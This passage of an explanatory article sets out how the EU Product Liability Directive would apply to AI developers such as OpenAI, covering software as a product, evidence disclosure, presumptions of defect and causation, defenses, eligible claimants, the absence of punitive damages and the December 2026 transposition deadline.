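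The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore probably fail in Europe. The company might do better citing the preamble, which says that information is not a product. It could argue that a wrong answer is only information, but a claimant would reply that the model that produced it is defective. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

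A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. American claimants can already demand internal documents, but in many European countries this would be a big change.

Under the directive, the court must presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, she may need to show only that it is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. These rules could help a family that cannot prove in detail what a longer test would have changed.

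The company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer could not rely on ignorance that came from skipping an available test.

Only individuals can recover under the directive. They can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, excluding things they use exclusively for work. If a hospital's computers failed, an injured patient could sue, but the hospital could not, nor could a rival developer that lost customers or a training run. Companies have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned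 it in 2025.

The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so the developer in the four-week example would still hurry even if every victim were fully compensated. Making claims easier to prove brings the damages the developer expects to pay closer to the harm, but cannot raise them above it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and must rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in May 2024 falls under the older 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software. Companies update their models frequently, so courts may have to decide when an update is large enough to count as a new product.
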